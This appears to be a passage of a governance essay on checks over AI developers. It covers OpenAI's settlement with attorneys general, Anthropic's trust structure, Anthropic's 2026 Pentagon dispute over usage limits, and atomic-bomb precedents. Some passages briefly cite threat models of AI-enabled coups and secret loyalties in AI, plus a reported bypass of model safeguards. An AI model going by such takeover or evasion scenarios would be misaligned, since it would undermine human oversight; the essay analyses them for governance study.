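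- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including that chair, must not be directors of the company.
- The attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.

California negotiated alongside Delaware and also obtained a commitment that OpenAI would stay in the state.

The attorneys general succeeded where the board had failed, which supports the idea that dependence was the board's main weakness. OpenAI's employees could not pressure the attorneys general by threatening to quit, as they had pressured the board. The company needed its new structure to raise money, and a lawsuit could have delayed it for years. But the attorneys general had unusually strong leverage because OpenAI wanted something from them. They would have less over an ordinary decision about a model.

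The terms correct some of what went wrong in 2023. The committee can stop a release without requiring the staff to accept a new leader. Its chair has a right to information that the old directors had to get from executives. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, although OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft also kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first.

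A nonprofit board could meet the independence condition with just two members who serve only on that board, while the rest sat on both boards and in effect supervised themselves. The power to halt a release is also less useful when the company uses a model only internally, and Forethought expects a plot to begin with internal use. The committee could still review how such a model is developed and require other precautions, but it would have to know what was happening.

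Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman might count as an attempt, but on balance, its outcome supports his argument. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, maintained that the settlement requires OpenAI to put safety and security first.

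At the end of 2026 the foundation still appoints the company's board, and its committee can still stop a release. It is less certain that the terms will last. In June a critic told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure got in the way of selling shares to the public at a good price, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

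Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, made a separate trust responsible for protecting its mission. Anthropic says the trustees have no financial interest in the company so that they can weigh the public's interests against those of shareholders.

The trust chooses directors through a special class of stock. When Anthropic set it up in 2023, the trust could choose one of five directors, rising to three as time passed or the company raised more money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It can now choose four of seven. It can generally remove those four as well, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public.

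The trust's majority has been less secure in practice. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, which gave the trust a majority of the board for the first time. Another director chosen by the trust resigned in May, and the seat was still empty in early October. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that this left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive able to break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

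If Anthropic's trustees decided that the chief executive should be dismissed, they would have to work through the board, because the filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If the three directors elected by shareholders opposed the dismissal, all four of the trust's directors would have to support it. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of doing so, the vote would succeed about 41 per cent of the time. The trustees could then replace any of their directors who had refused, but that might take too long, since OpenAI's crisis was over in less than a week. One of the trustees' four appointments also requires additional approval (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

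The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They must first notify a committee of Anthropic's board, whose members include Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister. Nasdaq normally requires such a committee to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board, according to Reuters in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The trust, which is meant to oversee management, has therefore freed management from one of the usual rules. The committee cannot veto the trustees' choices, however, or choose trustees itself.

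Establishing who can abolish the trust is harder. A legal paper that Fortune discussed in June, before the share sale, considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but warned that a supermajority of investors could end it. loops found no such power in the company's charter, which requires the trust's consent before the trust's special stock can become ordinary stock. loops concluded that the power must lie in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in October, and argued that the public should be able to read the rules under which somebody governs increasingly capable AI.

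Since the share sale, the founders have had a larger role. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that they can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees hold a class of stock that lets them vote only on limited matters. Leaders and staff acting together also defeated OpenAI's board, and at Anthropic the same alliance could win lawfully, by a vote. A vote would do less damage than a threatened walkout, but the trust would have little protection in a dispute like OpenAI's, where 97 per cent of the staff sided with the leader.

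Mowshowitz also considers the trust a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. Anthropic lists AI safety among the trustees' areas of expertise. Lichtenberg describes the four trustees in office in October as the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and a physicist who advises the government on security. They may well be good judges of people and institutions, but they would probably need help from the company or outside experts to judge whether a model is safe.

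Anthropic answers doubts about the founders by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and it wrote in the filing that provisions for changing the structure "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". It declined to comment further to Reuters. If somebody else obtained the trust's stock, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose. The founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover.

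None of these rules covers the kind of power Microsoft had in 2023, when it had no vote at OpenAI but became the alternative employer of almost the entire staff within one weekend. Seven companies bought $26 billion of non-voting Anthropic stock alongside the public sale in November 2026. Zinner counts five of them, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, as suppliers of Anthropic's chips or computing. The suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw some of its financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner cautions that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

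## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on use

A company that supplies AI to an army can keep some control over it through the contract. If the contract forbids a use, the army needs the company's consent to go ahead, and neither side can change the terms alone. In 2025 Forethought recommended that AI developers include rules against helping with a coup in their terms of service for government contracts. Anthropic already had similar limits in its terms for the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. In 2026 the department demanded that Anthropic drop them. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to exclude it from all federal business.

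### The terms and the ultimatum

Most of the facts are undisputed, and Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets them out in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has had a version called Claude Gov, which it gets through other contractors' platforms. The terms let it use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and to attack computer networks. They always ruled out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (broadly, the use of weapons that kill without a human decision).

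For a long time the department did not treat these two limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while discussing a new platform, it told Anthropic to remove every limit and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all the department's AI contracts.

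Hegseth met Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other suppliers, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a *supply chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers whose products might let someone sabotage or subvert government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats treated the company as both essential and a danger to national security.

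Amodei refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it wanted one.

### The government's measures

The government responded with four measures, two on 27 February and two the following week.

| Measure | What it required | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump's order | Every federal agency stops using Anthropic's technology, some after a six-month phase-out | Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out |
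| Hegseth's order | No company that does business with the military does any business with Anthropic | Lin struck it down, and the government conceded that no statute allowed it |
| Designation under a 2010 law | Anthropic may not supply the department's national security systems | Lin struck it down |
| Designation under a 2018 law | The department and its contractors remove Claude from the department's systems | An appeals court upheld it, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

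Hegseth's order went furthest because it covered work unrelated to the military. For example, a company that made engines for the air force would have had to stop using Claude in its accounts department.

The measures had effects before any court ruled on them. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner switched to a rival's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has no part in the dispute. In a lawsuit, Anthropic submitted its own estimate that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing. Lin gave that argument little weight because she had suspended the measures on 26 March, before the growth that the government cited.

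Accounts differ on how far the department had cut ties with Anthropic by the spring. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, wrote on 8 April that the department had cancelled its contracts with the company. But National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* cited reports that government staff and contractors were still using Claude under Lin's order. Government lawyers later argued before Lin that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts.

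### Two courts, two explanations

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by retaliating against it for publicly criticising the department, and had given it no chance to respond first. She also found that the company did not fit the 2010 law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will secretly sabotage a system, whereas Anthropic had argued openly over the terms of a contract.

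The government's four-page justification, by Under Secretary Emil Michael, warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot access a model once the department has installed it. The government did not contest this, and then argued instead that a future version might contain something harmful. Michael had also emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with his description of the company as an unacceptable threat.

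On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit took the opposite view of the 2018 law by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. The law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so it fails to work. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The company might have no kill switch, but it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department cannot keep using an old version for ever.

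Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of surrounding words such as "sabotage" and concluded that Congress meant deceptive acts, not a supplier's honest enforcement of its own terms. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant.

The two courts also disagree about what provoked the government. Lin thought it was Anthropic's public criticism, while Katsas thought it was the company's refusal to accept a contract term. If Lin is right, a government may drop a supplier that refuses a term but may not blacklist it for explaining why. Katsas's explanation is worse for anyone who hopes to share control by contract, because it means that refusing a term can be enough for a designation.

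Neither ruling settles the matter. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Supporters of the request included former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The court had not answered by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

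### The case for the government

Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut an army's budget, but neither voters nor Congress chose Anthropic's managers. If a use of AI is lawful, elected officials and the people they appoint should decide whether to adopt it, and if the law on surveillance is out of date, Congress can change it. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that it may not become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

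There is also a practical argument that soldiers need to know a tool will work when they use it. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority in the D.C. Circuit took seriously the risk that overly constrained AI models could shut down and cause important operations to fail. Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. An army would hardly have time to wait for a company's answer during a missile attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the limits themselves, but even a rarely used exception procedure could cause this problem.

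The same reasoning helps explain why the department wanted to exclude Anthropic as a subcontractor as well as stop buying from it. Contractors build Claude into their own products, so Claude's limits could affect the army through a supplier that had never agreed to them. Checking every such use would have been slow and expensive, and the majority accepted that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" instead.

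### The case for the supplier

Anthropic wanted to decide only what it sold. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and said that the company had never objected to a particular operation. An engineer who refuses to build a surveillance system leaves the state free to hire another, and most people would think it wrong to force the first one to do the work.

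Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and a manufacturer that knows how its product fails is well placed to judge that. This reason will weaken as the models improve, but the reason for limiting surveillance will become stronger. Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A shortage of staff also limits how far a government can use the powers it already has, so "all lawful uses" could permit much more once AI can do the work. The executive branch makes the first judgement about what is lawful, often in secret, and a court may not review it for years.

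The department has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the limits would have had little effect on its plans. But the next secretary could change those plans, which is why Anthropic wanted the limits in writing. That possibility may also be why the department did not want written limits.

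Both arguments are strong, and they conflict less than the rhetoric suggested. The department is free to buy its AI elsewhere, as Anthropic conceded from the start and Lin confirmed. The government's argument justifies that choice, and perhaps the removal of Claude from contractors' military products, but not a ban on selling Claude to an engine maker for its accounting. By the end, the government's lawyers no longer defended such a ban.

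### What a refusal costs the supplier

Forethought argues that contracts are a safeguard because a government cannot rewrite them by itself. This held in a narrow sense, because Anthropic never signed the new clause. But the government could quickly make refusal very expensive. Hegseth's order frightened customers even though no statute supported it, and almost four weeks passed before Lin suspended it. A company with less money or a weaker product might have given in before reaching a judge.

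The government also has powers over suppliers outside procurement. In June 2026, it imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, and the company shut down access to them, the technology blog Techdirt reported. Officials apparently acted because Amazon had told them about a way around the models' safeguards, so the controls may have been unrelated to the contract dispute. They still show that a state has many ways to put pressure on a company that depends on its permission.

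Anthropic also had some power, because its models were good. In April it briefed officials on Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and began discussing with the White House how the government could use it. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying the model around the same time. In September, four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Anthropic's head signed the White House Accord with President Trump. Apparently, a supplier that is hard to replace can refuse the government's demands and survive. But the government wanted Mythos largely to defend software, and there is no sign that it accepted the two disputed limits to get the model.

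### Whether several suppliers make the check stronger

Anthropic's refusal did not prevent the department from finding another supplier. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break. It said the deal included safeguards, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. A few days later, Sam Altman told employees that they might approve of one military operation and disapprove of another, but "you don't get to weigh in on that," according to a transcript that CNBC reviewed and Techdirt quotes. Some OpenAI and Google employees nevertheless filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the case history in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

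Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several developers, so that a secret loyalty in one company's AI cannot spread to every weapon. This protects the state from its suppliers, but it also makes abuse by the state easier, because the government needs only one supplier to agree. Suppose each supplier independently has an 80 per cent chance of refusing a particular abuse. A sole supplier would then block it 80 per cent of the time, but three suppliers would all refuse only 51 per cent of the time, and five only 33 per cent.

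Punishing one supplier also puts pressure on the others. According to Bot Mutiny, Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same label. Suppose each of three suppliers has an 80 per cent chance of refusing. If seeing the first one punished lowers the other two's chances to 50 per cent each, all three will refuse only 20 per cent of the time.

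A government with several suppliers can accept a refusal from one of them. If it depended on a single company, it would have far more reason to force that company to comply, and a court might be more willing to allow this. The company could also abuse its position as sole supplier.

A limit that binds all the suppliers would avoid the problem. They could each insist on the same clause, but the first to give way would win the contract, and an explicit agreement to hold out together might break antitrust law. Congress could instead write the two limits into law. The department could not then escape them by changing suppliers, and nobody could complain that unelected managers had imposed them. A contract would still add some protection, because a president willing to ignore the law would also need a supplier willing to help.

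### Whether a supplier knows how its model is used

Anthropic had a right to forbid two uses but could not tell whether the department complied. Claude Gov gives the department's prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the prompts or the scores, and it cannot change or switch off a model after delivery. These facts helped Anthropic in Judge Lin's court by disproving the fear of a kill switch, but they also mean that it relied entirely on the department's honesty to uphold the two limits.

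The war on Iran, which began the day after Trump's order, showed how little a supplier may know. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, a military system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

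Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June 2026, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*). So it remains unknown whether Claude contributed to the deaths, and Anthropic had no way to find out.

Even a full account might not have revealed a breach of contract. The terms ruled out autonomous killing, but they probably allowed Claude to help choose the target if a person approved the strike, as Amodei's description implies one did. A supplier would need to know about such cases to judge whether its limits were right.

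A supplier that cannot see how its model is used can find out only by asking, and the department held it against Anthropic that it had asked. Michael complained in his memo that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. According to press reports that Anthropic put before the D.C. Circuit, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to it. Michael still cited the episode as a reason to doubt that Claude would keep working.

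A supplier could enforce its limits technically rather than rely only on a promise, for example by training a model to refuse requests for mass surveillance. Forethought counts "technically enforced terms of service" among the safeguards that a leader cannot remove alone. Under the majority's reading of the 2018 law, however, training a model to refuse may count as manipulating it, whatever the motive, so the government could more easily label a supplier a risk the more strongly the supplier enforces its limits.

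An inspector with a security clearance who answers to Congress or a court could check compliance in Anthropic's place. The inspector could review the risk scores that Claude Gov already records and a sample of the prompts, then tell Anthropic only whether the department had kept to the terms. The company would learn nothing about operations and could not interrupt them, so the military would have less to fear from it.

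## The atomic bomb: the Quebec Agreement and the Baruch Plan

In the 1940s the United States twice considered sharing control of the atomic bomb. The Quebec Agreement of 1943 gave Britain a veto over its use. Britain never exercised the veto and gave it up in 1948. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put an international authority in charge of the whole technology, but it never took effect.

### What Britain could offer in 1943

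In 1941 British research on the bomb was ahead of American research, and President Roosevelt suggested a joint effort. Winston Churchill, the prime minister, took about two months to reply, and the two projects stayed separate. By July 1942 the Americans were overtaking the British. Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for the British project, warned Churchill that Britain's early discoveries were losing their value and that it would soon have little to bring to a merger. A few months later the Americans stopped sharing what they knew.

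By 1943 Britain had little to bargain with except Roosevelt's goodwill and a few physicists whom the Americans wanted. Building its own bomb would have taken about 20,000 workers, whom it could hardly spare during the war. On 19 August Roosevelt and Churchill signed an agreement to pool their countries' work on the bomb, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943). The two countries promised never to use the bomb against each other, not to use it against anyone else "without each other's consent", and to tell other countries nothing about it unless both agreed. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the project.

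In return, Churchill gave up any commercial benefit from atomic energy after the war beyond what the president considered fair. Each country could therefore block something the other might want to do. But the factories and the bombs would be in the United States, so the British veto depended entirely on an American promise.

### How Britain consented

On 30 April 1945 Field Marshal Wilson, a British member of the Combined Policy Committee, told London that the Americans would soon need an answer about using the bomb. Churchill and Anderson discussed little except the form of the reply. Churchill initialled the reply on 1 July, and Wilson delivered it at the Pentagon three days later. *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (Bundy and Makins, 1945) records in a few lines that Britain agreed to the use of atomic weapons against Japan. Britain set no conditions about targets,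 warnings or the number of bombs.

At the same meeting, the committee assigned all the uranium the two countries jointly acquired during the war to the American weapons programme. The British members pointed out that this left Britain without a reserve, according to the State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee*.

Historians disagree about why Britain consented so easily. Hymans (2009), in *Britain and Hiroshima*, describes two older explanations. Britain's official historians thought the government went along because it knew its opinion would make no difference and hoped to keep the Americans cooperative after the war. Other historians think Churchill was eager for the bomb because he saw it as a counterweight to the Soviet Union.

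Hymans argues that both explanations treat Britain as a unified actor. Anderson, Lord Cherwell (the scientific adviser) and Lord Halifax (the ambassador) all had doubts about using the bomb without diplomatic preparation. In March 1944 Anderson urged Churchill to brief the War Cabinet and the military chiefs and to have officials study international control. Churchill refused, writing "What can they do about it?" in the margin. Clement Attlee, who replaced him as prime minister eleven days before Hiroshima, said he had known "absolutely nothing" about the weapon.

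In practice, the veto gave one more person a say in the decision, and that person already favoured using the bomb. A wider group might at least have asked the Americans to warn Japan first, as Halifax privately suggested to the American secretary of war. Hymans thinks Britain had its best chance of influencing the Americans in 1944, when their policy was still unsettled. By July 1945 Britain could have changed the outcome only by refusing consent outright, and even then the Americans might have gone ahead.

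### How secrecy weakened the veto

A Soviet spy reported the Quebec Agreement to Moscow about two weeks after Roosevelt and Churchill signed it. Members of Congress first heard of it in May 1947, and Parliament in 1954. When a British member of parliament asked in 1949 what agreements existed on the bomb, a minister answered that no formal ones governed the cooperation (Hansard (1949)).

Roosevelt had also promised Churchill in 1944 that full collaboration would continue after the war. In 1946 Congress, unaware of either promise, passed the McMahon Act, which ended technical cooperation with every other country. Secrecy also made the agreement hard to repair. Arneson, the State Department's atomic energy adviser, recounts in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* that Britain sought a new agreement after the war. The Americans objected that they might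 have to register it with the United Nations, and worried about how publicity would affect the talks on international control.

In January 1947 Britain decided to build its own bomb. This fits Critch and Krueger's argument that a party with a share in one project has less reason to start another. Britain had set its own plans aside during the war to join the American project, and it revived them when cooperation broke down. But its leaders already wanted postwar British nuclear weapons before they signed the Quebec Agreement, so they might have built them even if cooperation had continued. The veto was also still in force in January 1947, but it did not make up for Britain's loss of access to American knowledge.

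### How Britain gave up the veto

Senators were alarmed to learn that their country needed British consent to use its main weapon. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* describes a November 1947 meeting between two of them and Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state. Lovett explained that Britain had wanted the consent clause partly because an American atomic attack in a European war would expose it to retaliation, but he still intended to get rid of the clause. Senator Arthur Vandenberg said that if the negotiations failed, he would feel bound to propose conditions on long-term American aid to Britain.

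This time Britain had uranium to bargain with. Since July 1946 the two countries had divided new ore equally, and Britain, which could not yet use its half, had accumulated about 3,200 tons while the American programme ran short. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, told Congress that the British negotiators had arrived with orders not to ship "a single pound" of it. Halfway through the talks they went home to consult and returned ready to agree. Lovett attributed the change to his argument that nobody in the West would be safe if American bomb production fell behind. Britain's need for economic aid probably mattered too.

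Under the settlement of 7 January 1948, known as the modus vivendi, Britain gave up its veto and most of its stockpile, and the United States got all the ore from the Belgian Congo for two years. The settlement freed Britain from the clause that let the president limit its atomic industry. Britain and the United States also resumed exchanging information in nine fields, though Lovett expected the Americans to "learn more than we give". The parties wrote the settlement as the minutes of a committee meeting, so it needed no Senate vote.

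Three years later, during the Korean War, Attlee tried to recover some of what Britain had lost. Jessup (1950) noted in *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* that President Truman promised not to consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. When Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing, Truman said no, because if a man's word was no good, writing it down would not make it better. Truman's advisers, who had recommended that he make no commitment, replaced the promise with milder wording in the public communiqué. The British removed the promise from the copy of the minutes they gave the Americans but kept it in their own.

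Britain's influence over the bomb depended on what the Americans still needed from Britain. They needed its scientists in 1943 and its uranium in 1947. Once Britain had supplied both, the Americans could ignore its wishes with few consequences.

### The international authority that Baruch proposed

In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission to propose ways of controlling atomic energy. Two months later, an American committee under Dean Acheson completed the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Acheson, 1946), which recommended that an international body own the dangerous parts of the technology. The financier Bernard Baruch presented an amended version to the commission on 14 June. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (Atomic Archive, 1946), called for an International Atomic Development Authority.

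The Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium. It would manage every plant that could make dangerous quantities of bomb material, own what those plants produced, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. Countries could run research reactors and other less dangerous facilities under licence. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world.

International ownership was meant to make inspection easier. If only the Authority could run dangerous plants, any other such plant would be a violation, whatever its owner said, and inspectors would not have to work out whether a country was really using its plant for peaceful purposes. They would still have to find hidden plants, so Baruch wanted them to have free access to every country. He also wanted the Authority to lead the world in atomic research, so that it could recognise misuse.

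Countries that broke the rules would face swift and certain punishment. Under the United Nations Charter, each of the five great powers could veto such a punishment, and Baruch insisted that no veto should protect a violator. He estimated that a country could have a bomb within 12 months of seizing one of the Authority's plants, which left little time for debate. Even without the veto, the other powers would have had to carry out the punishment, and punishing a country as strong as the Soviet Union could have meant war.

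Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its remaining knowledge only when the system of control was working and the penalties were in place. Truman had little freedom to offer more. Time's *international safety in a package* reported that Vandenberg had obtained Truman's promise months earlier to release no atomic secrets until a full security system was in effect.

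### The Soviet reply and the vote

On 19 June 1946 the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require the destruction of existing ones, according to a telegram from Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow. Only the United States had atomic weapons at the time. The Soviet Union followed with a plan for inspection in June 1947.

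| | Baruch's plan | Soviet proposals |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A working system of control | A ban on atomic weapons and the destruction of existing ones |
| Inspection | Free access for an authority that also runs the dangerous plants | A control commission with limited rights of inspection |
| Veto | None over punishment | The control commission is subject to the Security Council veto |
| Who takes the first large risk | The Soviet Union, by opening its territory and giving up its own project | The United States, by giving up its bombs |

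The commission approved the main principles of the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union abstaining. The Soviet Union voted against them in September 1947, and in May 1948 the commission adjourned indefinitely. These votes appear in an American government summary archived by the human rights organisation ICAAD. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

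### Why the plan failed

Some accounts blame Baruch for the plan's failure. The Nuclear Museum describes the original report as an opportunity to avoid an arms race and notes that the Soviet Union rejected the version Baruch had amended. Without a veto, the Soviet Union would have depended on the goodwill of a majority allied with the United States, and the vote of ten to none suggests that it had reason to worry.

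Others doubt that better terms would have helped. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* introduces documents from Stalin's files. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, which publishes those documents, concludes that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Soviet bomb project was already under way, and Stalin may have wanted the talks mainly to buy time or win public support.

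The United States was not fully committed to international control either. According to State Department minutes, General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, told the Combined Policy Committee in late 1945 that the joint American and British purchasing trust was trying to get exclusive control of atomic raw materials wherever they were. Half a year later, Baruch offered to put the same materials under the Authority. Buying them may have been a sensible precaution in case international control failed, but it is unlikely to have reassured the Soviet government.

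These explanations are compatible. Stalin's papers may show what he thought of the plan he was offered, but they can't establish how he would have responded to one that required the United States to take some of the early risk.

### Who gives up its advantage first

Two rivals can both prefer joint control to an arms race and still fail to agree on the order of the steps toward it. Suppose that joint control is worth 80 to each, an arms race is worth 60, and giving up one's weapons or project while the other cheats is worth nothing. Each will go first only if it thinks the other is more than 75 per cent (60 divided by 80) likely to keep its word. If neither trusts the other that much, neither will go first, and the result is an arms race.

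Smaller steps require less trust. If a party that goes first on one small step and is betrayed loses only 6, leaving it with 54, the step is worth taking when the chance of success is above about 23 per cent. This assumes that the remaining steps will follow once the first succeeds. Baruch's plan proceeded in stages, but the largest American concessions came at the end, so the Soviet Union would have been exposed for most of the process.

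A hidden bomb is a much greater threat to a country with no bombs than to one with fifty, so inspection has to work before the last bombs are destroyed. But the United States could have stopped making new bombs much earlier, keeping the ones it had while inspectors began work there and in the Soviet Union. Baruch insisted that even this halt wait until the full system was in place. He argued that a country needed a guarantee against other weapons, and perhaps against war itself, before giving up a winning weapon.

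A country also cannot take back knowledge it has shared, though it can expel inspectors or rebuild a bomb. This made the Americans reluctant to share early. The Soviet Union, in turn, had a reason to distrust American disarmament, since American scientists would still know how to build bombs if the agreement collapsed.

A leader's offer to share is most credible when the leader still needs something from the others. In the formal race models, a leader rarely wants to break a promise to share, because a close rival could still overtake it. The United States and Britain each felt the least need to bargain when their lead gave them the most bargaining power. In 1946 Baruch thought another country might need several years to build a bomb, so the United States had little to fear from a delay. Britain was ahead in 1941 and was likewise in no hurry to merge its program with the American one.

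### How far AI resembles the bomb

Several writers on AI governance want an international monopoly on advanced AI research, modelled on the Baruch Plan and the report it was based on. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect such proposals to face some of the same obstacles, but they also see important differences, including how hard AI is to detect and measure.

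Baruch's inspectors would have looked for mines and large factories. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting", and tests of what a system can do are often unreliable. The nearest equivalents to uranium are advanced chips and the data centres that house them, which inspectors can find and count. But Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. If they are right, controlling chips would help only temporarily and could not replace an agreement that developers had their own reasons to keep.

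Baruch admitted that the boundary between dangerous and harmless atomic work was not fixed and would need regular review. The boundary is even less clear for AI, because the same chips can train a model for medicine or one for designing weapons.

Governments also ran the bomb projects, so a treaty could have bound those projects directly. Private companies build the leading AI systems, so a state that signed an AI treaty would also have to make its companies obey. Rendall and colleagues cite a survey that found 72 projects aimed at human-level AI in 37 countries as early as 2020. Most were probably far behind the leaders, but an authority could not safely ignore them if the necessary hardware became cheap.

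Speed may be a harder problem. Baruch worried that 12 months was too short to detect and punish a violation. If AI comes to do most AI research, a lead of a few months could be decisive. An authority that took six months to discover a secret project and agree on a response might have been useful in 1946, but could act too late to stop an AI project.

Disarmament would be harder to verify for AI than for atomic bombs because AI models can be copied. Inspectors could watch the United States dismantle a bomb, and building a new one would take scarce material and a large factory. A country that handed its best AI model to an international authority could keep a copy of the weights, and nobody could prove that it hadn't. A plan under which one side disarms last makes little sense if neither side can show that it has disarmed. The authority would therefore have to control the computers needed to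 run a copy on a large scale.

Rendall and colleagues think cooperation on AI safety could succeed even if joint control fails, because no country gains if a rival loses control of its AI. They point out that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A leading country can share such methods without giving up its lead. But a method that makes AI more obedient may also make it more useful to a rival's army, so countries may not want to share everything that would make AI safer.

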